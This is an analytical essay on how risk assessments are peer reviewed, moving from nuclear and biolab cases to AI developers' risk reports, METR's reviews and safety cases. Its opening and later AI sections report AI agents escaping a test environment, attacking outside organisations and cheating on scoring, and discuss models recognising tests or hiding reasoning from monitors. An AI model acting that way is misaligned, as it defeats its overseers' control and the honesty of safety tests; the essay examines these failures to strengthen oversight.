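| The result is a global catastrophe | 0.01 | Judgement |

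The product is two in a million per year. If the last two values are each ten times too low, the correct product is 1 in 5,000 per year, even if the first three are accurate.

The top row now has a real example. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SMARTmania reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to work out how the test was scored and cheat on it. Analysts can use incidents like this to estimate how often models escape, but only if developers disclose them and report how many comparable tests ended without an escape. These incidents are much less useful for estimating the risks in the bottom rows.

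The steps in the bowtie are also unlikely to fail independently. A model that can hide from its developer is probably more capable than most, and so more likely to be able to keep itself running and avoid a shutdown. If the third and fourth values were both 0.5 among models that escape notice, the yearly probability would be 1 in 2,000, or 250 times the original figure. Reactor analysts call this problem common-cause failure, but a capable AI system, unlike a pump, might also look for the weakest safeguard. Each safeguard's average failure rate in ordinary tests would then be a poor guide to how it would perform against such a system.

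## Organising a peer review of a risk assessment

Outside reviewers may notice that a value is a guess, that two safeguards share a weakness or that a branch has been left out, but they cannot supply the data missing from a table like the one for an escaped AI model. Their chance of noticing such problems depends largely on decisions made before they start reading: when the review starts, who picks the reviewers, what questions they get, what they can see, whether they check the summary, how the authors must respond and who can stop publication.

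Outsiders reviewed two American assessments twice each, which makes it easier to compare the effects of these decisions. One is NUREG-1150, the study of five nuclear plants that the NRC commissioned to replace the Reactor Safety Study. The NRC released drafts in 1987 and 1989 and the final version over the winter of 1990–91. The other is the Department of Homeland Security's assessment of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility, a livestock disease laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas. The government planned it to replace a laboratory on Plum Island, off Long Island, so work on foot-and-mouth disease would move from an island to a state with many cattle. The department produced the assessment in 2010 and revised it in 2012.

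### When the review starts

Reviewers who first see an assessment when it is finished can do little except ask for the work to be redone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission released the first draft of its risk assessment in February 1987, and three outside committees examined it. The largest, chaired by William Kastenberg of the University of California, Los Angeles, complained that an unreasonably short schedule had dictated the analysis of how accidents begin and had led to shortcuts and possibly serious omissions. When the commission met for a briefing in 1988, its staff had spent nearly a year on the extra work that the reviews required.

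The project had its own reviewers from early in the work on the second draft. Senior consultants first examined the method for estimating accident frequencies, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Severe Accident Risks*, the volume of the final report that contains the comments and replies. A quality-control team then checked the work periodically for more than two years. Review took about a quarter of the resources.

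Early review catches mistakes while they are easy to fix, but people who have advised a project for two years may find it hard to criticize a method they helped to shape. The NRC therefore also needed outside reviewers for the second draft. A committee can partly combine early review with an outside view by reporting in stages. The laboratory's reviewers issued a preliminary letter report, which the National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* reprints as an appendix to their full findings.

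### Who appoints the reviewers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission invited Kastenberg to form a committee and let him choose the other 13 members. According to its *Findings of the Peer Review Panel on the Draft Reactor Risk* (1988), the panel called its own meetings and set its own agenda. Each member wrote a separate report, and nobody asked them to agree. This makes dissent easy to see (Frank von Hippel had to put his in a footnote to the Lewis report), but readers have to weigh 14 opinions for themselves.

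A smaller committee under Herbert Kouts of Brookhaven National Laboratory examined only the draft's treatment of uncertainty. Its five members included Norman Rasmussen, who had led the Reactor Safety Study, and Hanauer, who had interviewed him for that job in 1972. Both knew the subject extremely well. But the Lewis group had criticized Rasmussen's team for understating uncertainty, and he was now judging whether the NRC's treatment of it had improved.

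The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, set up the third committee itself, so the committee was independent of the NRC, though not of the industry. One member worked for Virginia Power, which owned Surry, one of the five plants in the study.

In 1989 the NRC formed a new committee, again under Kouts, to review the second draft. Kastenberg, Rasmussen and Leo LeSage, who had chaired the American Nuclear Society's committee, joined it. They could tell whether the NRC had dealt with their earlier complaints, but a committee that includes the chairmen of all three previous reviews is unlikely to find something those reviews missed.

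After government auditors raised concerns about the department's analysis for the laboratory, Congress asked the National Research Council to evaluate it. The council, which is unrelated to the nuclear regulator with the same initials, was the operating arm of the National Academy of Sciences and appointed its own committees. This is the strongest of the four arrangements because the department could neither pick its reviewers nor dismiss them.

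### What the reviewers have to answer

The NRC asked the 1989 committee five questions. The first was whether the staff had dealt with the Kastenberg panel's comments. The second was whether they had described the uncertainties adequately, and whether expert elicitation was a suitable way to obtain them. The other three were how rare an accident must be before analysts can ignore it, whether the methods could become standard, and what needed more research. The NRC did not ask the committee whether the estimates were right.

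On the question of rare accidents, the committee thought it reasonable to drop accident sequences below 1 in 10 million for a plant with a core-damage frequency of about 1 in 100,000 per year. That is safe only if not too many sequences are dropped, since a hundred just under the limit would together double the estimate. The committee also advised caution about any core-damage estimate much below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, because analysts could not be sure they had covered human behavior and external events such as earthquakes. Ord and colleagues later made a similar argument about far smaller probabilities.

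The laboratory's reviewers had a broader job, and they found omissions that checking the arithmetic would not have revealed. In the National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010), the committee wrote that the department had left out the risk from the daily cleaning of large animal rooms. The department had also overlooked how close the site was to a university's veterinary clinics and football stadium, and that staff would move between university buildings. A worker with virus on his boots could therefore come into contact with sick animals, or with thousands of people on their way home to farms.

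### Access to models and data

Even well-connected reviewers see only part of a large assessment. In *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*, Taylor (1990), the NRC's executive director, sent the second Kouts report to the commissioners. The reviewers wrote that they could not repeat the analyses or assess whether the results were complete or correct, and that they could not always determine what the analysts had assumed. Most of the information about fires was in supporting documents that they did not review, and the contractors were still writing some of the other supporting documents.

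The material the reviewers did see shows why access matters. The project needed thousands of results to calculate the uncertainty in the release of radioactive material. Its detailed computer programs were so expensive to run that it used them for perhaps 10 or 20 cases per plant and obtained the rest from simple equations fitted to those cases. A reader who saw only the smooth distributions in the final graphs would have no reason to suspect that most of the results came from these equations.

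The reviewers also learned that the project had applied some expert opinions to conditions the experts had not assessed. Structural engineers had estimated the pressure at which a reactor's containment building would fail if the pressure rose over several hours. The analysts later realized that they also needed to consider a rise within seconds, so they adapted the engineers' answers themselves. They did not show the new figures to the engineers, and the documents available to the reviewers did not include them.

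### Checking the summary

The Lewis group had found that the Reactor Safety Study's Executive Summary described the study poorly, so reviewers were bound to look closely at how NUREG-1150 presented its results. They found the first draft inscrutable, partly because of its graphs. In the second draft, the staff used ordinary probability distributions with the mean and median marked, and Kouts's committee endorsed the change. The last six chapters drew general lessons from the results, and the American Nuclear Society's reviewers thought some of these lessons had no apparent basis in the analysis. The staff revised those chapters before publication.

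In the laboratory case, the reviewers used the department's own estimates to calculate the headline figure, a nearly 70% chance that an escape from the laboratory would cause an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease within 50 years. This equals about 2.4% a year if the risk is constant. Reviewers of a summary that gives only a yearly figure should convert it to a figure for the laboratory's whole lifetime, because the public will be exposed to the risk for that long.

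Government Executive's *Panel* (2010) reported the 70% figure with the department's estimated cost of $9 billion to $50 billion, and added that the reviewers thought both the risk and the cost could be significantly higher. The 70% therefore came from an assessment that the committee considered flawed, and was never the committee's own best estimate.

### Written replies

Besides the committees' reports, the NRC received 55 letters about the first draft, totalling about 800 pages. The Reactor Safety Study had ignored or evaded some of its critics, but this time the staff published a volume of comments and replies. Taylor sent it to the commissioners in *Final Version of NUREG-1150, Volume 3* (1991). The staff grouped similar comments and paraphrased them, which could make a strong objection seem weaker, but anyone could read the original letters in the NRC's public document room.

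Some replies describe real changes. Critics objected that the first draft left out earthquakes and fires, so the staff added them for two of the five plants. They agreed that the other three should have had the same treatment but said they lacked the time and money. They gave a similar reason for not calculating the uncertainty in deaths and contamination outside the plant. These answers are unsatisfying, but readers can see from them exactly what is missing.

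One critic found it unsettling that the uncertainties seemed to have grown after more than a decade of research. The staff replied that Rasmussen's team had rigorously calculated only the uncertainty in component failure rates and had estimated the rest very roughly. They considered the new study's wide ranges an honest description of what people knew about severe accidents.

### Redoing the expert elicitation

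On one subject, a written reply would not have been enough. Kastenberg's panel had called the first draft's polling of experts seriously flawed, so the project did it again. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* explains that the new procedure answered criticism from both the Lewis group and the first Kouts committee. It worked as follows:

1. The project formed seven panels, each for one technical subject, with members from industry, universities and national laboratories.
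2. Specialists in elicitation trained the members to express their beliefs as probabilities.
3. Other experts presented the evidence, and the panel discussed it.
4. The members had several weeks to read, consult colleagues and make their own calculations.
5. Each member gave a probability distribution in a private interview and wrote down the reasons for it.
6. The analysts averaged the distributions, giving every member the same weight.

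All the committees that reviewed the second draft thought this much better, though it was exhausting, since some experts had to supply several thousand numbers. The answers still depended on which experts were chosen. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's standing panel of outside advisers, gave an example in a letter of November 1990. The first draft's experts had thought that one type of containment building would probably fail early in an accident. The new experts split between those who thought early failure likely and those who thought it unlikely. Similarly, one way for molten fuel to overheat the containment was a major part of the risk in the first draft and much less important in the second, although the advisers said the experts in the first study had had essentially the same evidence about it.

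A single expert could have a large effect on the results. The estimates of earthquake risk relied partly on five seismologists working for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who each distributed weights among eight models of how the ground shakes. Four of them gave no weight to one model, but the fifth, who had invented it, gave it all of his. Averaging gave the model a weight of 20%, and it was the main reason Livermore's estimates were consistently higher than those of a rival group. If such a model gives a frequency 100 times higher than the others, a weight of 20% raises the mean about 21-fold.

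Hora and Iman, who had helped to develop the methodology, list the promotion of diverse opinions among the principles for selecting experts (*Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, 1989). The NRC's advisers disagreed and would have chosen people mainly for their knowledge of the subject. If the purpose is to find out how uncertain a field is, leaving out its minority views would give a false answer. That is a reason to consult the seismologist with the unpopular model, but not necessarily to give his model a fifth of the weight.

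After all this work, the uncertainty in the core-damage frequency looked surprisingly familiar:

| | Surry, 1975 | Surry, second draft | Peach Bottom, 1975 | Peach Bottom, second draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median core-damage frequency, per 100,000 reactor-years | 6 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 0.19 |
| Error factor | 5.8 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 6.8 |

The medians fell partly because the owners had improved the plants. The error factors hardly changed for Surry and rose by half for Peach Bottom, although the Lewis group had called the old bounds greatly understated. This does not show that the old bounds were wide enough, because the figures in the table cover only accidents that begin inside the plant, and the newer study still left out sabotage, bad management and accidents during shutdown.

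### From 70% to 0.11%

The Department of Homeland Security also redid its risk assessment in response to its reviewers. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012), written by a second committee, compared the two results. The revised assessment covered 142 events that could release foot-and-mouth virus, including tornadoes and earthquakes, and put their combined probability at about 0.11% over 50 years, or 1 in 46,000 per year. The estimated yearly risk had fallen by a factor of about 1,100.

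Some of the fall may have been real, because by 2012 the engineers had developed the design much further and the department had more safeguards to take into account. The method had also improved. The National Research Council committee called the new quantitative model an important advance and commended the department for addressing many of the earlier criticisms.

The committee did not accept the number, though. The National Research Council report cites "questionable and inappropriate assumptions" behind the probabilities and the amounts of virus released. In particular, the committee thought the rates of human error were too optimistic and poorly supported. It also thought the department had underestimated how much virus would be available to escape and had mishandled the ways in which one failure makes another more likely.

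Each of these assumptions can change the result greatly. Common-cause failure affects people as well as pumps, since a worker in a hurry may both skip the shower and carry out contaminated equipment. If each lapse happens once in 100 exits, and half of those who skip the shower also carry something out, the two coincide 50 times as often as they would if they were independent. Underestimating the amount of virus on the equipment also lowers the estimated chance that an animal outside catches the disease. If three of the values multiplied in an estimate are each ten times too low, the result is a thousand times too low.

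Such a low estimate should also have prompted doubts. A total of 1 in 46,000 per year, divided among 142 events, averages about 1 in 6.5 million per year for each. If just one of those events happened on average once in 1,000 years, the chance of a release over 50 years would be about 5%, however accurate the other 141 estimates were.

Reviewers had found serious faults in both assessments, and nobody had produced an estimate that they accepted. The two figures therefore do not show that better engineering had cut the risk from 70% to 0.11%.

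### Who can stop publication

None of these reviewers could stop an assessment from being published. The NRC's commissioners kept the power to approve the final version of NUREG-1150, and Kouts's committee urged them to publish without waiting for more research. The Kastenberg panel had no formal power, but the NRC redid much of the study after the panel criticised it. In the final report, the NRC's staff told readers to stop using the first draft.

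According to the National Research Council report, Congress barred the department by law from committing construction funds for the laboratory until the first evaluation was complete. The law did not require the evaluation to be favorable. The reviewers concluded that the department's assessment was not entirely adequate or valid, and Congress then asked for a revision and another review. The second committee was also critical, but the government eventually built the laboratory in Kansas.

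Giving reviewers a veto over publication would make them harder to ignore, but it would also let them suppress an inconvenient estimate, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with its 1965 update on reactor accidents. It seems better to let the authors publish on condition that the review appears with the assessment. The NRC belatedly arranged this for the Reactor Safety Study in 1979.

### US government rules

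The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned much of this into a general rule in its Peer Review Bulletin of December 2004. Federal agencies must have influential scientific information reviewed before they release it. The strictest requirements apply to assessments that could have an effect of more than $500 million in any year, or that are novel, controversial or likely to set a precedent. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society set a separate rule for the nuclear industry in their standard for probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs).

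| Decision | Peer Review Bulletin, strictest level | Nuclear PRA standard |
|---|---|---|
| When review starts | Before the agency releases the assessment | After analysts build the PRA, and again after they upgrade its methods |
| Who can review | Experts who did not work on the draft, and only rarely the agency's own employees | Experts who neither did nor directly supervised the work they review |
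| What they consider | The science and its uncertainties, leaving policy to the agency | Whether the PRA meets the standard's technical requirements |
| What they see | Enough background on the main studies and models | The model and its documents, from which they can take samples |
| How the authors answer | In writing, and in public | By resolving the reviewers' findings |
| Who can block use | The agency itself | The NRC, when a plant relies on the PRA in an application |

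The bulletin requires an agency to publish the reviewers' report with its own response. The agency can still choose the reviewers, write their questions and reject their advice, provided it gives reasons.

The nuclear standard goes into far more technical detail, with hundreds of requirements that reviewers check a PRA against. Reviewers may come from other electricity companies or from contractors, so people who review another plant's PRA may later have their own reviewed by that plant's staff. The NRC relies on these reviews so that it doesn't have to examine every PRA in depth. The reviews show that an analyst has used accepted methods, but not that a core-damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 is correct.

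In January 2006 OMB proposed another bulletin, on the content of risk assessments. It would have required agencies to report influential estimates as a range with a central value instead of a single number, and asked them to compare the risk with others familiar to the audience, as the Reactor Safety Study's summary had done with lightning and meteorites. OMB asked the National Academies to review the proposal. The Academies' committee supported the aim of better risk assessment but in January 2007 called the bulletin fundamentally flawed and advised OMB to withdraw it. Among other things, the committee objected to imposing one set of technical standards on agencies with very different work, and to the lack of any study of compliance costs. OMB dropped the bulletin and that September issued a memorandum of general principles. Federal agencies therefore have a binding rule on how to review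 a risk estimate but no equivalent rule requiring them always to report a range.

President Trump's executive order on "Gold Standard Science", signed in May 2025, also tells agencies to use science that is transparent about error and uncertainty and has had unbiased peer review. The White House science office issued guidance in June 2025, and agencies began publishing their plans that August. The order binds agencies until a president revokes it or a court blocks it, but outsiders cannot sue to enforce it. Many scientists objected that it puts a political appointee, who could overrule the experts, in charge of handling alleged violations.

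The order also discourages agencies from relying on highly unlikely and overly precautionary scenarios unless the law requires it or the scenarios are pertinent to the decision. Studies of rare disasters are about unlikely scenarios, so whether an agency can rely on them depends largely on how it interprets "pertinent".

### Delay, capture and false reassurance

NUREG-1150 took almost five years and cost $17 million. The analysts had stopped collecting new information in early 1988, so some of it was nearly three years out of date when the final report appeared. Delay matters most when an assessment has found something that needs fixing. At the Zion plant in Illinois, the loss of cooling water to the main pumps accounted for 85% of the estimated core-damage frequency. The owner promised changes that would cut the estimated total frequency to about a seventh. The reviewers wanted the study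 published quickly partly because other owners were waiting to use it as a guide to examining their own plants.

Capture is harder to measure. The NRC's advisers learned that the study's budget could pay for only about 20% of the experts on the elicitation panels. The rest came from the NRC or its contractors, so the panels favoured people whose employers depended on the agency. Most people who understand reactor accidents have worked for the regulator or the industry, and AI developers looking for outside reviewers have a similar problem. An organiser can at least publish each reviewer's ties and add people from neighbouring fields, such as chemical safety, who have less to lose.

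A favorable review can also make an estimate look more certain than it is. The NRC's advisers worried that the level of detail in NUREG-1150 would lead readers to overestimate how much was known about severe accidents. They recommended publication, but said that only people who thoroughly understood the study's limitations should use its results.

Bayes' theorem shows roughly how reassuring a clean review should be. Suppose an assessment has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a serious flaw, and reviewers would find such a flaw 80% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 1 in 500. By Ord and colleagues' rule, if disaster has a probability of 1 in 1,000 when the argument is flawed, the chance of a missed flaw still adds about two in a million to the risk. This is 2,000 times a reported figure of one in a billion.

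Another review, by different people who are equally likely to catch the flaw, would reduce the chance that the flaw remains from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 2,500. If the new reviewers have the same blind spots as the earlier ones, the chance stays at 1 in 500.

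## Who reviews the risk assessments of AI developers

Regulators and Congress arranged most of the reviews of nuclear plants and the Kansas laboratory. AI developers mostly arrange their own reviews, under policies they wrote and can change. As of late 2026, the developers have let a few outsiders see a lot, but the outsiders have no power to stop anything.

### Carlsmith's 5% and his reviewers

One of the earliest public reviews of a numerical estimate of AI risk dealt with a report that no developer had written. In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, estimated the chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* he called his views personal and "rough, unstable", and said they were not the foundation's. He split the catastrophe into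 six steps, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied:

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Capable AI systems that plan and understand strategy become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 21% |
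| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

A later summary, *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, records that Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% a year afterwards.

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the draft of Carlsmith's report. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the comments of the twelve reviewers who eventually agreed to publication, with some of Carlsmith's replies. An economist declined. The twelve reviewers' probability estimates ranged from less than one in a million (David Thorstad, a philosopher) to more than 75% (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential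 risk?"* calls the report clear and well reasoned, but its 5% estimate "much too low".

Some of the spread in the reviewers' estimates comes from multiplying probabilities. A reviewer who gives each of six steps a 95% probability gets an overall estimate of 74%, while 60% per step gives 4.7% and 10% per step gives one in a million. With estimates this far apart, any pooled figure would depend mainly on the rule used to combine them.

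Some critics objected to estimating the risk as a chain of steps. If a respondent is unsure about every step and answers 50% each time, the implied risk is 1.6% when catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, but 98.4% when safety requires six things to go right. The "multiple stage fallacy" is getting a low probability by splitting an event into many steps, underestimating the probability of each and ignoring other routes to the same result. Good Judgment, a company that runs panels of superforecasters, later had 21 of them review the report. According to *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the company added a question about this fallacy to their survey.

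The process compares well with the nuclear reviews in some ways, since anyone can read the reviewers' comments next to Carlsmith's answers and see each reviewer's own estimate. But Carlsmith's employer commissioned the reviews, and nobody had to reconcile the results. The reviewers also had no model or data set to inspect. All six probabilities were Carlsmith's judgements, so a reviewer who disagreed could do little except offer different ones.

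### What Anthropic's policy requires

AI developers hold test results, training records and logs of how their models behave, all of which a reviewer could examine. Some of this evidence goes into risk reports, in which a developer assesses the risk its models pose and argues for that assessment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing one every three to six months. In the version effective from 8 July, each report must cover at least four threats: known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types of these weapons, sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. For each threat, Anthropic must set out its evidence and safeguards and assess the remaining risk. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the overall risk.

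The policy doesn't require a probability or an interval. When Anthropic introduced the reports in February 2026, it said they would "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but its main ratings have been phrases such as "very low".

Anthropic must get outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model *and* Anthropic has redacted the public version so heavily that readers can't judge whether they agree with it. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, calls this a very high bar. Anthropic itself judges whether a report meets both conditions.

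Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors, has also been able to request a review of any report. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewers, who need to know how tests can mislead, for instance when a model behaves well because it recognises a test. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individual reviewers may not have a close personal relationship with anyone there.

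In a full review, reviewers receive the report with only the redactions the law requires. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on the evidence, reasoning and conclusions, and on the redactions in the public version. It does not promise to reply in writing.

Outside review usually comes too late to affect the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the company's scaling policy, approve the risk report and any related plans to release a model. They then send the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and to the outside reviewers within a week after that. Anthropic says it will try to have future outside reviews finished before the board's review. The board and the Trust have to give their own approval only if the case for going ahead depends largely on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks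 anyway.

### METR's review of the February 2026 report

Anthropic has arranged several outside reviews that its policy did not require. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, conducted most of them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the first. In March 2026, its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* examined a similar document about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw unredacted text for both reviews.

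In May 2026 METR (2026) published its review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The model did so well on most of the relevant tests that they no longer showed what it could not do, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the tools around it, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher.

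The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 49% and one who thought it was zero would both have chosen it, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the risk was very low. The sample was also small. If a tenth of the staff thought the model was close to the threshold, 16 people chosen at random would include none of them about 19% of the time.

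Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also pointed out that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, although the summaries it saw gave no sign that Anthropic had pressed them.

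METR's more basic objection was that ruling out full automation is not enough, because progress might still speed up dramatically if AI systems did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic had also used AI research as an early indicator for every other science. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it, and said it lacked the expertise in biology and cybersecurity to check.

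METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own measurements of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. In the terms Ord and colleagues used for the LHC, METR found the argument inadequate and then supplied a separate reason to think the risk was low.

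Much of the evidence behind the "Risks from automated R&D" section of Anthropic's risk report was never included in the section. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the reviewers received the survey questions, Anthropic's internal review and some results of its monitoring for faster AI progress. They did not consider whether Anthropic was right to keep this material out of the public report, and Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions in the section.

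METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic redact sensitive information from METR's review, and because the process was a pilot, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. It made no redactions and allowed publication. METR wants to limit this control to redactions in future, which seems right, because a reviewer who knows that the company can veto the review may soften it without being asked.

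METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would make its planned corrections. An appendix lists the two objections that the corrections would remove, one of which concerns the miscounted answer. METR asks people to read the original version. Publishing both versions gives readers something close to a recorded reply from Anthropic, although they learn of it through the reviewer.

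METR began its official review on 6 March and published it on 8 May. The review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had by then. NUREG-1150 took almost five years, but reactors change slowly, whereas two months may be a long delay for an AI company.

METR had more freedom in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed several companies at once, because none of them had the right to approve the report. METR still warned that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

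### The August report

Anthropic published its next risk report, which was 186 pages long, in August 2026. The report raised the rating for misalignment, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* pointed out that the Trust could have demanded an outside review but had not.

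The part on misalignment is built rather like a probabilistic risk assessment without the numbers. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes how Anthropic divides the risk into three kinds of misalignment and treats each as a product:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic then argues qualitatively that the factors are small. Several of these arguments assume that its models have no strong covert capabilities, meaning they cannot reason or act in ways monitoring would miss. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this assumption were false. A reactor analyst would treat such a failure as a common-cause failure and try to estimate its probability.

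thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice a misbehaving model, because its models had already attacked real organisations during tests with unintended internet access, and the company found out only in a later review. The report also includes a review written by Claude, the model under assessment. Claude raised some of the same concerns as the human critics, but nobody could call it an independent reviewer.

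Anthropic had also changed its threshold for new weapons. The Next Web reports that it used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to the August report, Anthropic's models may give such groups significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the new wording better reflects the threat it is worried about, which may be true. But a reviewer who checked only whether the models met the current threshold would miss the change.

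### Reasons for secrecy and for ratings in words

Anthropic said it redacted some text from its 2025 pilot report because it would have made misuse easier, and other text because it would have revealed commercially sensitive information with too little benefit to the public. The first reason is hard to dispute, since a full account of how a company monitors its models would also show how to evade that monitoring. The second is weaker because the company benefits from the secrecy while the public bears the risk. METR read the full text of the pilot report and judged the redactions. This kind of outside review is a reasonable compromise if readers trust the reviewers.

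Developers also have reasons for not giving numbers. Anthropic says that it can't yet specify in advance which tests would show that a model has crossed a threshold, so its policy calls for a strong argument instead. It admits that developers may differ widely on what makes an argument good. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed one threshold already depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

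Outside researchers have similar doubts about the tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from the tests about any setting except the one tested. A probability calculated from such results would mostly reflect the analysts' judgement. That is a good argument against giving a single precise figure, but a wide interval is still possible. The experts on the NUREG-1150 panels gave such intervals for accidents that nobody had ever seen. A reviewer could at least argue with a range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, whereas "very low" might mean either of those figures.

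### Safety cases before training

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers write a safety case before they start training a model more capable than existing ones. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use under particular conditions. British regulators have long required them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

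The proposal followed a summer in which OpenAI's models caused problems before their release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the company's highest category of cyber risk. A review that starts when a model is ready for customers would come too late to address either problem.

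Before training, there is no model to test, so a developer's risk assessment has to rely on smaller models, predictions of what the new model will be able to do, and tests of the safeguards around the training run. The developer would need to revise the assessment as training went on, and somebody would have to decide which results should stop the run.

A safety case doesn't have to contain a number, but its claims must be specific enough to check. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, has agreed to assess four such claims for OpenAI:

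1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behavior.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Reviewers should ask whether the safety case requires all four claims to be true or only one. If any one is enough, the case looks much stronger. But the claims are unlikely to be independent, because a model that can hide its reasoning could make the second, third and fourth all look true when they are false.

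### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly made the same promise. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that neither had settled who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or who they would report to.

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with the developer should do this job. Accenture would fail that test. It might also fail Anthropic's own standard for reviewers of its risk reports, under which a team's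 success should not depend entirely on working with Anthropic and similar companies.

The agreement with METR that Anthropic announced on 15 October is much stronger. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Employees may speak to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, confidential legal advice and the architecture of the models. METR can publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic has given up its veto but can still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

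METR is the only organisation in the highest tier of access. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that large banks get whole teams backed by decades of established procedure. Bank examiners also work for a regulator that can give orders, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

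OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with the evaluators Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators get unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, depending on the task, but they cannot read the company's internal messages and can talk only to certain people. The assignments are also short. Apollo has six people for four months, and Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for misalignment. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

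METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed something broader. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi compares its role to contract work. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

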